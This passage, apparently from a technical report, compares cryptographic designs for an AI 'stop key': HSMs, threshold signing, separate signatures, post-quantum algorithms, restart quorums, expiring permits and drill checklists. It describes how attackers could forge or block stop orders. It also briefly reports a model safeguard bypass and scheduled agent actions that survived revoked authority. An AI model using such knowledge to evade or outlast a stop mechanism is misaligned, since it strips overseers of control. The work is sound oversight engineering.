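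The policy still accepts FIPS 140-2 devices whose certificates are "historical", NIST's term for certificates that government agencies can no longer rely on for new purchases. NIST scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to become historical on 21 September 2026, so a company buying an HSM now should look for one validated to FIPS 140-3.

HSMs have protected the root key since 2010, through 63 ceremonies. IANA's present device, the Luna, has a much shorter record, because its key took over signing only on 11 October 2026.

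### What backs threshold signing

The FROST specification, RFC 9591, was published in June 2024. It is an informational document rather than an internet standard. It comes from the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises the internet's standards body but does not set standards. Developers can use it to write compatible programs, but it has no certification scheme like the one for FIPS 140.

Threshold ECDSA has the longer record in commercial use. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes it as the production baseline for firms that hold digital assets for clients. That is evidence that the method can work every day at scale, though many of those firms used the software with the BitForge flaws.

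Porechna, who works for a company developing an alternative, points out that ordinary HSM firmware cannot compute one keyholder's part of a threshold signature. Keeping a keyholder's share inside an HSM during signing therefore requires custom firmware, which the maker's existing certificate would not cover.

A seller may still advertise a threshold product as FIPS-certified, but the certificate might cover only an HSM that stores the shares or a software library that does the hashing. A buyer should look up the certificate and compare its product name, version and list of algorithms with what the keyholders will run. Even a certificate for the whole product would not show that its joint protocol meets a NIST standard, because NIST has not written one for such protocols.

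NIST is collecting material that might lead to one. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invite teams to submit methods for signing, decrypting and generating keys jointly. Teams must first present a preview of their plans. NIST lists 60 entries from three rounds:

| Preview talks in 2026 | Entries | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| 26–29 January | 26 | 23 |
| 7–8 July | 10 | 10 |
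| 30 September to 13 October | 24 | 21 |

About 40 of the entries involve signing, including FROST and several versions of threshold ECDSA. The others cover subjects such as zero-knowledge proofs and computing on encrypted data.

The timetable has slipped. In January, *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandão, 2026) listed October as the month for full submissions, but the third round of previews ended only in mid-October, and NIST has yet to confirm new deadlines. Each full submission must contain a specification, open-source software, performance measurements and notes on patents. Public analysis and a report will follow, and the report may recommend further steps, so a NIST standard for threshold signing is probably years away.

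A company could already put some of the call's requirements to any supplier of threshold software. Brandão and Peralta ask for a proof that the scheme stays secure when participants actively cheat, and for a discussion of how it recovers after an attacker has compromised some of them. In the category for existing NIST algorithms, an ordinary verifier must also accept the joint signature.

### The warning about elliptic curves

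On 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies did not see an "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The statement does not name the affected algorithms or mention signatures, but it says NIST's quantum-resistant standards are not affected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027.

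An advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December gives more detail. It tells operators of national security systems to list the algorithms they use, for signatures among other things, and to look for ones outside its approved suites. Its examples include

- EdDSA, the family to which Ed25519 belongs
- ECDSA on any curve other than P-384 and P-521
- pairing-based cryptography, which includes BLS.

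These examples cover most of the threshold signatures in use. RFC 9591 defines FROST for five combinations of curve and hash function, none of which uses P-384 or P-521.

*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the one behind Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, mainly because the advisory flags these curves but not RSA. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack.

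Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that Google's Chrome will soon stop trusting P-256 for the certificates that authorities use to sign other certificates, but will still trust 2,048-bit RSA there. By NIST's published estimates, P-256 should be the stronger of the two. Garrett takes Chrome's decision as a sign that P-256 is now the weaker one, but says nobody outside knows by how much. He thinks Ed25519 may be affected too.

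For a stop key, a break of this kind would have the same effect as a flaw like ROCA in the HSM. Anyone who took a verifier apart could compute the private key, even with threshold signing.

Until the facts are public, a company should not make Ed25519 or P-256 the only algorithm its verifiers accept. If an operator cannot yet use a quantum-resistant algorithm, the NSA allows P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, and 2,048-bit RSA for some older systems. The DNS root key is a 2,048-bit RSA key.

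An ordinary HSM can use either stopgap, but the choice is harder for threshold signers. They could run threshold ECDSA on P-384, which is complex, or adapt FROST to P-384 and write special software for the verifiers. They could also share an RSA key. Victor Shoup published a practical scheme for this in 2000 in which each signer sends only one message, but it relies on a dealer who sees the whole key at the start.

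### Quantum-resistant signatures from an HSM

A large enough quantum computer could compute private keys for RSA and for every elliptic curve, including P-384. This matters most for public keys built into chips or firmware, which may have to last ten years or more. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Other federal systems have longer. Otto gives a 2030 deadline for the whole transition, while Porechna gives the end of 2031 for signatures on the most important systems.

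NIST has approved several quantum-resistant signature algorithms. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA and LMS rely only on a hash function.

| Algorithm | Typical size of a signature | In an HSM | With threshold signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | Widely available | FROST |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 384 bytes | Widely available | Possible, most simply with a dealer |
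| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | In recent firmware | Proposals under study |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | In some recent firmware | Very costly |
| LMS | About 1,500 to 3,000 bytes | In some firmware | Very costly |

The larger signatures would burden a web server that sends thousands a second, but a stop order needs only one.

Thales, Entrust and Utimaco had released HSM firmware with ML-DSA by the end of 2025, but support for SLH-DSA and LMS varies more between makers. A buyer should check that the device's certificate lists the algorithm, because it may cover only an older firmware version that lacks it. The keyholders' procedure stays the same when the signature algorithm changes.

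An LMS key is a large set of one-time keys, and an attacker who sees two different messages signed with the same one-time key may be able to forge a signature on a third. NIST therefore requires the private key to stay inside the hardware that created it, which rules out the encrypted copies that IANA sends to its second site. A company with two sites would need a separate LMS key at each. It could join the two under one public key or load both public keys into the verifiers. SLH-DSA does not have this problem with reuse, so its keys can be copied and restored like RSA keys.

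### Sharing an ML-DSA key

ML-DSA resembles the Schnorr signatures that FROST produces. In both schemes, the signer picks a random mask y, obtains a challenge c and publishes z = y + c·s, where s is the private key. In ML-DSA, however, s consists of small numbers and z must be small too.

Suppose c·s is always between −2 and 2, and the signer picks y between −10 and 10. If the signer published z = 12, anyone could work out that c·s was 2, because y cannot exceed 10. The signer therefore discards any z outside the range −8 to 8 and starts again with a new mask. Every value of z in that range is equally likely whatever the key is, so publishing z reveals nothing about the key. A real signer needs about four or five attempts on average.

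This causes two problems for a group of keyholders. Shamir's multipliers were no larger than 3 in the 2-of-3 example, but they can be enormous in a real system, so the keyholders' contributions would no longer be small. The keyholders also have to decide together whether to discard an attempt without revealing the discarded value, because that value could expose part of the key.

One remedy for the first difficulty is to write the key as a sum of small random numbers and give each keyholder several of them. A 3-of-7 quorum needs 21 numbers, one for each possible pair of keyholders, and each number goes to the five keyholders outside that pair. Any three keyholders together have all 21 numbers, but any two lack the number for their own pair. The method suits only small groups, since a 10-of-20 quorum would need 167,960 numbers.

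Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, three entries in NIST's list, aim to produce ML-DSA signatures that ordinary verifiers accept. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* gives Mithril's full title, which refers to "Secret Sharing with Short Shares". Guilhem Niot, who presented Mithril, published a related design with colleagues in 2025 that supported at most six signers. Each device needed only a few milliseconds to compute a message. If Mithril has the same limit on signers, a company would have to settle for a quorum such as 3-of-6.

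NIST's list does not give group sizes or speeds for any of the three, and the teams don't have to provide measurements until their full submissions. Speed is unlikely to matter much for a stop key, since ten attempts with three exchanges each would add about six seconds of message travel time between opposite sides of the world. The maturity of the software matters more, because the history of threshold ECDSA suggests that the first implementations will contain serious mistakes. Patents may also be an obstacle, since the Mithril and TALUS teams have declared that patents or patent applications may cover their designs.

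### Why hash-based signatures are hard to share

SLH-DSA and LMS are the cautious choices for a public key that must last, because their security doesn't depend on assumptions about lattices or elliptic curves. But they are the hardest to use with threshold signing. Keyholders can each compute part of a Schnorr signature and add the parts together. A hash-based signer has to put secret numbers through a hash function, and keyholders can't get the hash of a secret by hashing their shares separately and adding the results.

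Porechna reports that Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas have ruled out efficient "black-box" protocols for threshold signing with the standard hash-based schemes. In a black-box protocol, participants feed inputs into the hash function and use its outputs, but do not work with the internal steps of its calculation.

The keyholders would instead have to carry out the internal steps of the hash function jointly, on data that none of them may see. Each hash involves thousands of these steps, and the compact version of SLH-DSA calls the hash function about two million times for one signature. Porechna considers this much computation impractical.

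Kelsey, Lang and Lucks avoid the joint calculation by preparing material in advance, but this requires a trusted setup or a large store of data. Porechna rejects this approach for custody firms, which sign constantly. It might be more acceptable for a stop key that signs a few dozen orders in its lifetime, though a trusted setup brings back the dealer that distributed key generation removes. Research on threshold hash-based signatures continues, with two entries, Haystack and TALH, on NIST's list.

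A company that wants a hash-based stop key soon can therefore realistically either keep the whole key in an HSM or use separate signatures and have the verifiers count them. Porechna's own proposal adds a check based on secret shares to the second option.

### Being able to replace the algorithm

New attacks can also weaken quantum-resistant algorithms. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme not yet in production use. A threshold version of HAWK is still on NIST's list. In the week of the NSA's advisory, Anthropic also published a theoretical advance against the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Otto reports that the company found no practical break but said its long-term confidence had fallen somewhat. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its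 standards.

This is a reason not to depend permanently on any single algorithm, though not a reason to avoid ML-DSA. Changing algorithms is difficult in hardware. Garrett gives the example of the security chips in many computers. Most of those more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, and their owners cannot add ML-DSA with a software update. A chip with one stop key and one algorithm built into its circuits, as in Petrie's design, would be even less adaptable.

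A company could build two algorithms into its verifiers from the start, say RSA and ML-DSA, each with its own public key. It would then have to decide what counts as a valid order:

- If either signature is enough, an attacker who breaks one algorithm can issue a false stop.
- If the verifier demands both, the attacker has to break both algorithms, but the loss of either private key blocks a real stop.

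A company that is more worried about a blocked stop would accept either signature and retire a broken key quickly. Valsorda similarly argues that certificate authentication is secure only once no vulnerable key remains in the list of trusted keys.

The order that retires a key needs a signature too. If each stop key could retire the other, an attacker who broke RSA could use the RSA key to remove the ML-DSA key. A third, hash-based key, reserved for replacing the other two, would be safer. The company would use this key perhaps once in several years, so it could tolerate slow signing and large signatures, and keep the key in an HSM. Software updates for the verifiers need the same protection, because anyone who can forge an update can replace all the keys at once.

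To change algorithms with a hardware-held key, the company updates or replaces the HSM, creates a new key at a ceremony and distributes the public key. With threshold signatures, as Porechna points out, it also needs a new protocol, new distributed key generation and a new security analysis, and for hash-based algorithms no practical protocol may exist. With separate signatures, keyholders can change algorithms one at a time, but a quorum that includes one keyholder with a weak algorithm is only as secure as that algorithm.

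## Choosing and combining the two for an AI stop key

A fictional company runs AI agents in data centres in Canada, Ireland and Japan. It has seven keyholders, one each from the company itself, the data centre operator, an insurer, an auditor, two universities and a consumer group. Any three of them may stop the agents. The company wants a valid stop order to reach all three sites within 15 minutes of requesting one.

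That target is ambitious. Lido, a service that pools customers' deposits on the Ethereum blockchain, has a committee that can pause withdrawals in an emergency. In a June 2024 drill, its members had to get online, agree what to do, and prepare, check and send the pause order. According to *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle*, this took slightly under 25 minutes, partly because the test system displayed the order poorly.

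To authorise and deliver a stop order within 15 minutes, the company would need to have at least four keyholders on call at any hour, familiarise them with the order templates in advance, and page them at the first serious alarm. It might allow 5 minutes to reach three people, 7 to decide, 2 to sign and 1 to deliver the order.

### Four designs under the same tests

The company considers four designs:

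1. Ceremony-only key: an HSM sits in a safe in Ireland, and three keyholders go there to unlock it.
2. HSM with remote approvals: each keyholder signs an approval with a personal key, and an HSM that is always on signs the order once it has counted three.
3. Threshold signing: the keyholders use FROST with a 3-of-7 quorum.
4. Separate signatures: software at each data centre counts the keyholders' personal signatures.

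| Test | Ceremony-only key | HSM with remote approvals | Threshold signing | Separate signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order within 15 minutes | Only if a pre-signed order fits | Yes, with keyholders on call | Yes, with keyholders on call | Yes, with keyholders on call |
| One malicious keyholder | Can withhold one vote | Can withhold one vote | Can withhold one vote and spoil some signing attempts | Can withhold one vote |
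| Three keyholders unreachable | Three of the other four must travel | Three of the other four must approve | Three of the other four must be online together | Three of the other four must sign, at any time before the deadline |
| Keyholders' network fails | They can still sign, but someone must deliver the order | Approvals must reach the HSM another way | Devices need another channel for two exchanges | Each signature can take its own route |
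| One compromised device | If it is the HSM, the attacker can sign alone | If it is the HSM, the attacker can sign alone | The attacker gains one share | The attacker gains one vote |
| Disputed false stop | Film, script and door logs | Signed approvals, unless the attacker bypassed the count | Nothing, unless the company collected approval records | Three personal signatures on the order itself |

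The ceremony-only key fails the first test because the keyholders live in three countries. It suits planned work, for which IANA can reserve the following day in case a ceremony overruns or fails.

All four designs survive one malicious keyholder and three unreachable ones at the same time, but this leaves exactly three honest people, all of whom must answer. If each answers 90% of the time, the company gets its order 73% of the time.

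Threshold signing and separate signatures differ most on the network test. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes long, so a keyholder could send it by text message or read it over the phone as 128 characters, without needing a reply. FROST requires two rounds of messages, and the same three devices must complete both. Separate signatures have less of an advantage if they are quantum-resistant, because those signatures are far too long to read out.

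If a data centre has lost every connection, someone on site would have to load the stop order by hand under any design. No design can stop an attacker who takes over a verifier from making it ignore valid orders, though this affects only the verifier's own site.

In the dispute, separate signatures are stronger evidence than approval records. Under the other designs, an attacker who obtains the key can produce a valid order that nobody approved. With separate signatures, an order is invalid unless it carries three personal signatures. A keyholder could still claim that someone had hacked the device.

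### An HSM that counts approvals

An HSM that counts remote approvals is appealing because keyholders need no joint protocol and verifiers need only one public key. Some custody firms already work this way. Porechna describes a rule engine that checks each approver's ordinary signature on a transaction and then signs with a master key.

The HSM should count the approvals itself. If a separate server counts them, an intruder on that server can make the HSM sign without any approvals, much as the intruder at DigiNotar got around the office rule about a second employee. Even with the count inside the HSM, an attacker who breaks into the HSM can bypass the quorum. To meet a 15-minute target, the HSM must also stay on, unlocked and connected at all times, which gives up the protection of storing it in a safe.

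*The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) compares such designs on three properties. No family in the survey has all three, but Porechna does not claim that a design with all three is impossible.

| Design | An ordinary one-key verifier accepts the result | No single device can sign alone | The algorithm can change without a new quorum system |
|---|---|---|---|
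| HSM with remote approvals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Threshold signing, with DKG | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate signatures | No | Yes | Yes |

The company must therefore decide which property it can do without. Its own software checks stop orders at the data centres, so it can change the verifier, and the "no" in the last row is only a minor drawback.

### The case for separate signatures

Software distributors have counted separate signatures for years. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, gives a verifier the list of keys it may trust for each task and the number that must sign. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, uses this framework. According to its documentation, it has five root keyholders, each with a hardware token, and three must sign by default. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) set out a plan for five people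 from different companies and regions to create their keys on a live stream, without gathering in one room, while viewers checked each public key as it appeared.

The main objection to separate signatures is that every change of keyholder means updating every verifier. The Update Framework makes this much easier. Its verifiers start with a set of root public keys, and the root keyholders sign a list of the keys that may perform other tasks. To replace the insurer's keyholder, the company would have the root keyholders sign a new list, which all three data centres would download without having to install new software.

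A data centre that misses the new list will keep counting the former keyholder, and an attacker might block the download to cause this. Lists need version numbers so that nobody can restore an old one, and the company needs an alarm when a site has an outdated list.

Software can also miscount signatures. In 2020 the developers of The Update Framework's client disclosed that it counted several signatures by the same key separately, so one keyholder could meet a threshold of three by signing three times. OSV's *Incorrect threshold signature computation in TUF* (2020) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2020-15093 Detail* describes a similar flaw in a separate library called tough, where an attacker could copy one valid signature several times to meet the threshold.

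Either mistake would turn the company's 3-of-7 rule into 1-of-7, which is as bad as the worst flaws in threshold software. However, a tester can find either mistake in a minute by sending an order with the same signature three times, whereas THORChain's developers and auditors missed the flaws that emptied its vault. Fixing the mistake would mean updating every verifier, while a fix to threshold software has to reach only seven devices.

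With separate signatures, a stolen key stays useful until the company removes it from the list, so a thief can collect three over several years. Threshold keyholders can refresh their shares, which makes stolen shares useless. But a personal key can stay inside a cheap hardware token and never leave it, whereas the usual HSM firmware cannot compute with a FROST share.

The other drawback is that anyone who sees an order can see which keys signed it. The company could publish the keys without names, but an observer could still tell that the same three keys had signed two orders and might work out whose they were.

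Threshold signing is worth its complexity in two situations. One is when the verifier accepts only a single key, as an AI chip with a public key built into its circuits would. The other is when the quorum must stay private, for instance because the keyholders would face threats. Neither applies to the fictional company's data centres, so separate signatures are better there. If the company later bought chips with a fixed public key, it could add a threshold key for those chips alone.

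### An offline key that certifies a short-lived threshold key

If the company needs threshold signing, it can limit the damage from a stolen key by combining both methods. An HSM in a safe holds a long-term key, which signs only certificates. Verifiers use each certificate to check which threshold key may sign stop orders, for which data centres, and until when. The DNS root key similarly signs Verisign's keys.

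A quarterly cycle could run like this:

1. The seven keyholders create a new threshold key by DKG and make test signatures.
2. At a ceremony, the keyholders unlock the HSM, check the fingerprint of the new public key and have the HSM sign a certificate for it.
3. The company sends the certificate to all three data centres, and each confirms that it accepts a test order signed with the new key.
4. The verifiers retire the previous certificate, and the keyholders delete their old shares.

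In an emergency, the keyholders sign with the threshold key and the HSM stays in its safe. A keyholder who leaves takes no part in the next DKG. Old shares and forgotten backups become useless because the verifiers no longer accept the old key. Refreshing the shares would not achieve this. Step 4 matters because the Chainflip thief kept spending from an old key after the network had created new ones.

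If a ceremony fails and the certificate expires, nobody can stop the agents. Lido's earlier pause contracts had the same problem, because each expired after at most a year and renewing it took a new contract, checks and two votes. In the discussion of *CircuitBreaker*, the 2026 proposal to replace them, one supporter pointed out that a gap between expiry and renewal leaves the service effectively unprotected. The company could issue certificates that last six months and replace them every three months, so that one missed ceremony would not leave it without a valid certificate.

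The offline key also still exists in one piece, so someone who extracted it could certify their own threshold key and issue false stops. This attack is harder than one on an HSM that is always online, but the quorum does not prevent it.

A verifier that can check certificates can often be programmed to count signatures too. The company could then have the offline key certify a list of seven personal keys instead of using joint signing. The threshold version makes most sense when the hardware can follow a chain of certificates but cannot count signatures, or when the quorum must stay private.

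### The dual gate

Porechna proposed another combination in July 2026. At least three keyholders must both sign a stop order with their personal keys and contribute shares that rebuild a one-time "seal". A thief who steals three signing keys cannot issue a false stop without the shares, which the keyholders store separately.

In advance, the keyholders jointly create a batch of numbered slots, each good for one order. A slot contains two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, which nobody knows whole. Each keyholder has a share of both, and the verifiers store a commitment to every share. The seal for an order is

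k₁·x + k₂,

where x is a number computed from the order and the slot.

In the 2-of-3 example modulo 11, let k₁ be 5, with shares 8, 0 and 3 as before, and let k₂ be 2, with shares 6, 10 and 3. Let x be 3 for this order.

- Keyholder 1 computes 8·3 + 6 = 30, which is 8 modulo 11.
- Keyholder 2 computes 0·3 + 10 = 10.
- The verifier combines them with Shamir's multipliers: 2·8 − 10 = 6.

The whole secrets give the same seal, since 5·3 + 2 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. Each keyholder signs their result and reveals their two shares for that slot, so the verifier can check the shares against the commitments. Each keyholder sends one message, and they do not need to be online at the same time. They can also change signature algorithms without changing the shares.

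Revealing the shares creates the main weakness. If three keyholders approve an order that no verifier carries out, their shares for that slot are public while the slot is still open. A thief with their three signing keys could attach those shares to a different order, so the company would have to cancel the slot whenever it abandoned an order.

Having three data centres makes this harder, because once the one in Canada has accepted an order on slot 12, the thief could reuse the revealed shares at the one in Japan if slot 12 were still open there. Porechna therefore requires all verifiers to share a single record of used slots, but a stop that depends on this record fails when the record is offline. Giving each data centre its own batch of slots would remove the need for a shared record. Porechna calculates that each of 20 members would send only about 12 megabytes to set up 10,000 slots.

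The second gate adds nothing if the keyholder keeps the signing key and the shares on the same laptop. For a plain 3-of-7 count, secret sharing also seems to add little, because the verifier checks each revealed share individually. Seven lists of one-time codes, stored away from the signing keys, would apparently stop the same thief. Secret sharing is more useful for rules that depend on hidden information, such as a running total that no single keyholder is allowed to see.

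The design also needs custom verifiers, which can see who approved. Porechna has published proofs and a demonstration program, but lists open questions about which setup protocols are suitable and how to refresh the shares without interruption. An HSM could apply both checks before signing with a master key, which would work with a one-key chip. But that HSM could again sign alone if someone broke into it. For now the company would do better to use separate signatures from hardware tokens.

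### Why restarting should take more people

If any three of the seven keyholders could restart the agents as well as stop them, a stop might not last, because three of the four who did not order it could immediately reverse it. To prevent this, the restart quorum must be larger than the number of keyholders who did not order the stop. With N keyholders and a stop quorum of M, the restart quorum must be at least N−M+1, which here is 7−3+1 = 5.

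| Order | Quorum | Keyholders who can force it | Keyholders who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for one hour | 1-of-7 | 1 | 7 |
| Stop | 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 |
| Restart | 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |

The three who stopped the agents can now keep them stopped until at least one changes their mind. Requiring more people to restart than to stop also makes sense because a false restart could release a dangerous system, while a false stop interrupts a service. A restart is rarely urgent, so the company has time to reach five people. The one-hour pause follows THORChain's *Emergency Procedures*, which tells operators that the matter is no longer time critical after the first pause, because others can extend the pause.

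Several blockchain services already make stopping easier than resuming. OlympusDAO lets any two of ten signers disable parts of its system. It accepts such a low quorum because the signers can only pause the system and cannot switch anything back on. *Lido Dual Governance Emergency Committee* describes a seven-member committee in which four members can activate an emergency mode that stops decisions from taking effect automatically, but five are needed to carry out decisions in that mode or reset the system.

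The drawback is that three corrupt keyholders could stop the agents and then refuse to restart them. Lido limits this danger with pauses that end by themselves. Under *LIP-28*, a committee can extend a temporary pause indefinitely, but only if five of its six members agree, so the larger quorum is needed to prolong a stop, not to end it. That suits a financial service, where a long freeze harms customers. A dangerous AI agent, however, would resume whenever two of the six refused to extend the pause. The company should let the one-hour pause lapse, but not a stop that three people have signed. If it suspects those three, it can use the offline key to replace them.

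With separate signatures, the same seven personal keys can serve both quorums, because the verifier requires a different number of signatures for each type of order. A threshold scheme needs two keys, one shared 3-of-7 and the other 5-of-7.

The restart order should also state what may resume. Perez found that none of forty AI governance instruments fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. Anthropic's response to the US government's order of June 2026 is a better model. The company trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order, and restored access to its models in stages. The fictional company could likewise restart in Ireland first and require a new order for the other two sites. In Fernandez's scheme for halted agents, a decision to resume similarly covers one resumption within a stated scope.

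A delay before a restart would give people time to object. *Use Case Specific Requirements*, a guide to shared control of blockchain accounts, recommends a waiting period during which a smaller group can veto a transaction. It suggests requiring two more signers than the usual quorum to skip the wait. With a restart quorum of five, skipping it would take all seven signers.

### Running only while a permit lasts

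The company could instead let its agents run only while they have a valid permit, which the keyholders renew. If the signatures needed for renewal were missing, the agents would stop when the permit expired. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences of this kind for AI chips. When a licence runs out, the chip shuts down or continues at reduced capacity.

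| Rule | What halts the agents | What keeps them running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop orders, 3-of-7 | 3 signatures | 5 keyholders refusing or absent |
| Permits, 3-of-7 | 5 keyholders refusing or absent | 3 signatures |
| Permits, 5-of-7 | 3 keyholders refusing or absent | 5 signatures |

The quorum therefore has to change with the method. Under 5-of-7 renewal, three keyholders can stop the agents by refusing, just as three can under 3-of-7 stop orders. But under renewal, absence also counts as refusal, so in the test with three unreachable keyholders, the agents halt even though nobody wanted them to.

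A network outage can also cause a stop. A Japanese data centre that loses its connection cannot receive a stop order, but it cannot receive a new licence either, so it halts by itself. An attacker could cut the connection to cause a false stop. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days and preparing other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or couriers with storage devices. Petrie's chips count operations instead of hours and start with no licensed operations each time they are switched on. After a power cut in Japan, the chips there would need new licences before they could work again.

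The longer a permit lasts, the longer the agents can keep running after the keyholders refuse to renew it. If each permit lasts three days and is renewed daily, the agents can run for another two to three days after a refusal. Meeting the 15-minute target would take at least 96 renewals a day, which people cannot approve by hand. Their devices would have to sign automatically, so a signature would no longer show that anyone had made a decision. With threshold signing, automatic renewal would also give an attacker a new signing session every 15 minutes, so an attack that needs 16 sessions would take four hours.

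The company could use stop orders to halt the agents quickly and three-day permits to halt them at any site that an order cannot reach. If each keyholder answers nine times out of ten, a daily 5-of-7 renewal fails about once in 39 days, but the agents halt only after three failures in a row. This should almost never happen by chance, although a long outage or a public holiday could cause it. Separate permit keys for each country, as Petrie proposes for batches of chips, would keep one theft from affecting all three sites.

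### Setup and drill checklist

Before the stop key enters service, the company should:

1. Check the threshold after key generation. Exactly three keyholders should be able to produce a valid order and two should not. With separate signatures, the verifier must also reject one signature sent three times. With threshold signing, the devices must check that nobody has secretly raised the threshold.
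2. Put a scope, a serial number and an expiry time in every order. The expiry time is the last moment at which a verifier may accept the order. It must not end the stop, which lasts until a restart order arrives.
3. Limit retries. The coordinator should leave out any device after one unexplained failure until someone has inspected it, but the limit should never lock the whole key.
4. Test the restart rule. The verifiers should reject a restart order with four approvals and accept one with five.

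Every quarter, it should:

5. Page the keyholders without warning, at a different hour each time, and measure the time until all three sites confirm the halt. If this regularly takes 25 minutes, the company should improve the rota or admit that it cannot meet the target.
6. Rehearse with the real verifiers, on a small group of machines that actually halt. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* reads back the state of whatever it has paused and reports an error if the pause did not take effect. Data centres should do the same.
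7. Schedule a job that tries to act after the stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, found that a scheduled action still went through when the operator had only cancelled the task or withdrawn its authority. It failed once the service receiving the action also refused anything begun under the old authority. A site that cannot tell whether such work remains should report "unknown" and not "stopped".
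8. Disconnect one data centre and have its staff load the order by hand.
9. Ask every keyholder to sign something, even those the drill does not need. Lido's committees lose their power to pause if they fail to do this within a set period, at present a year. The company should respond to a missed deadline with an alarm and a replacement, because automatic removal could leave too few people to order a stop.

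When a keyholder leaves, the company should replace them the same week and confirm that all three sites have the new list or certificate. It should also send a test order signed with the old key to check that every verifier rejects it.
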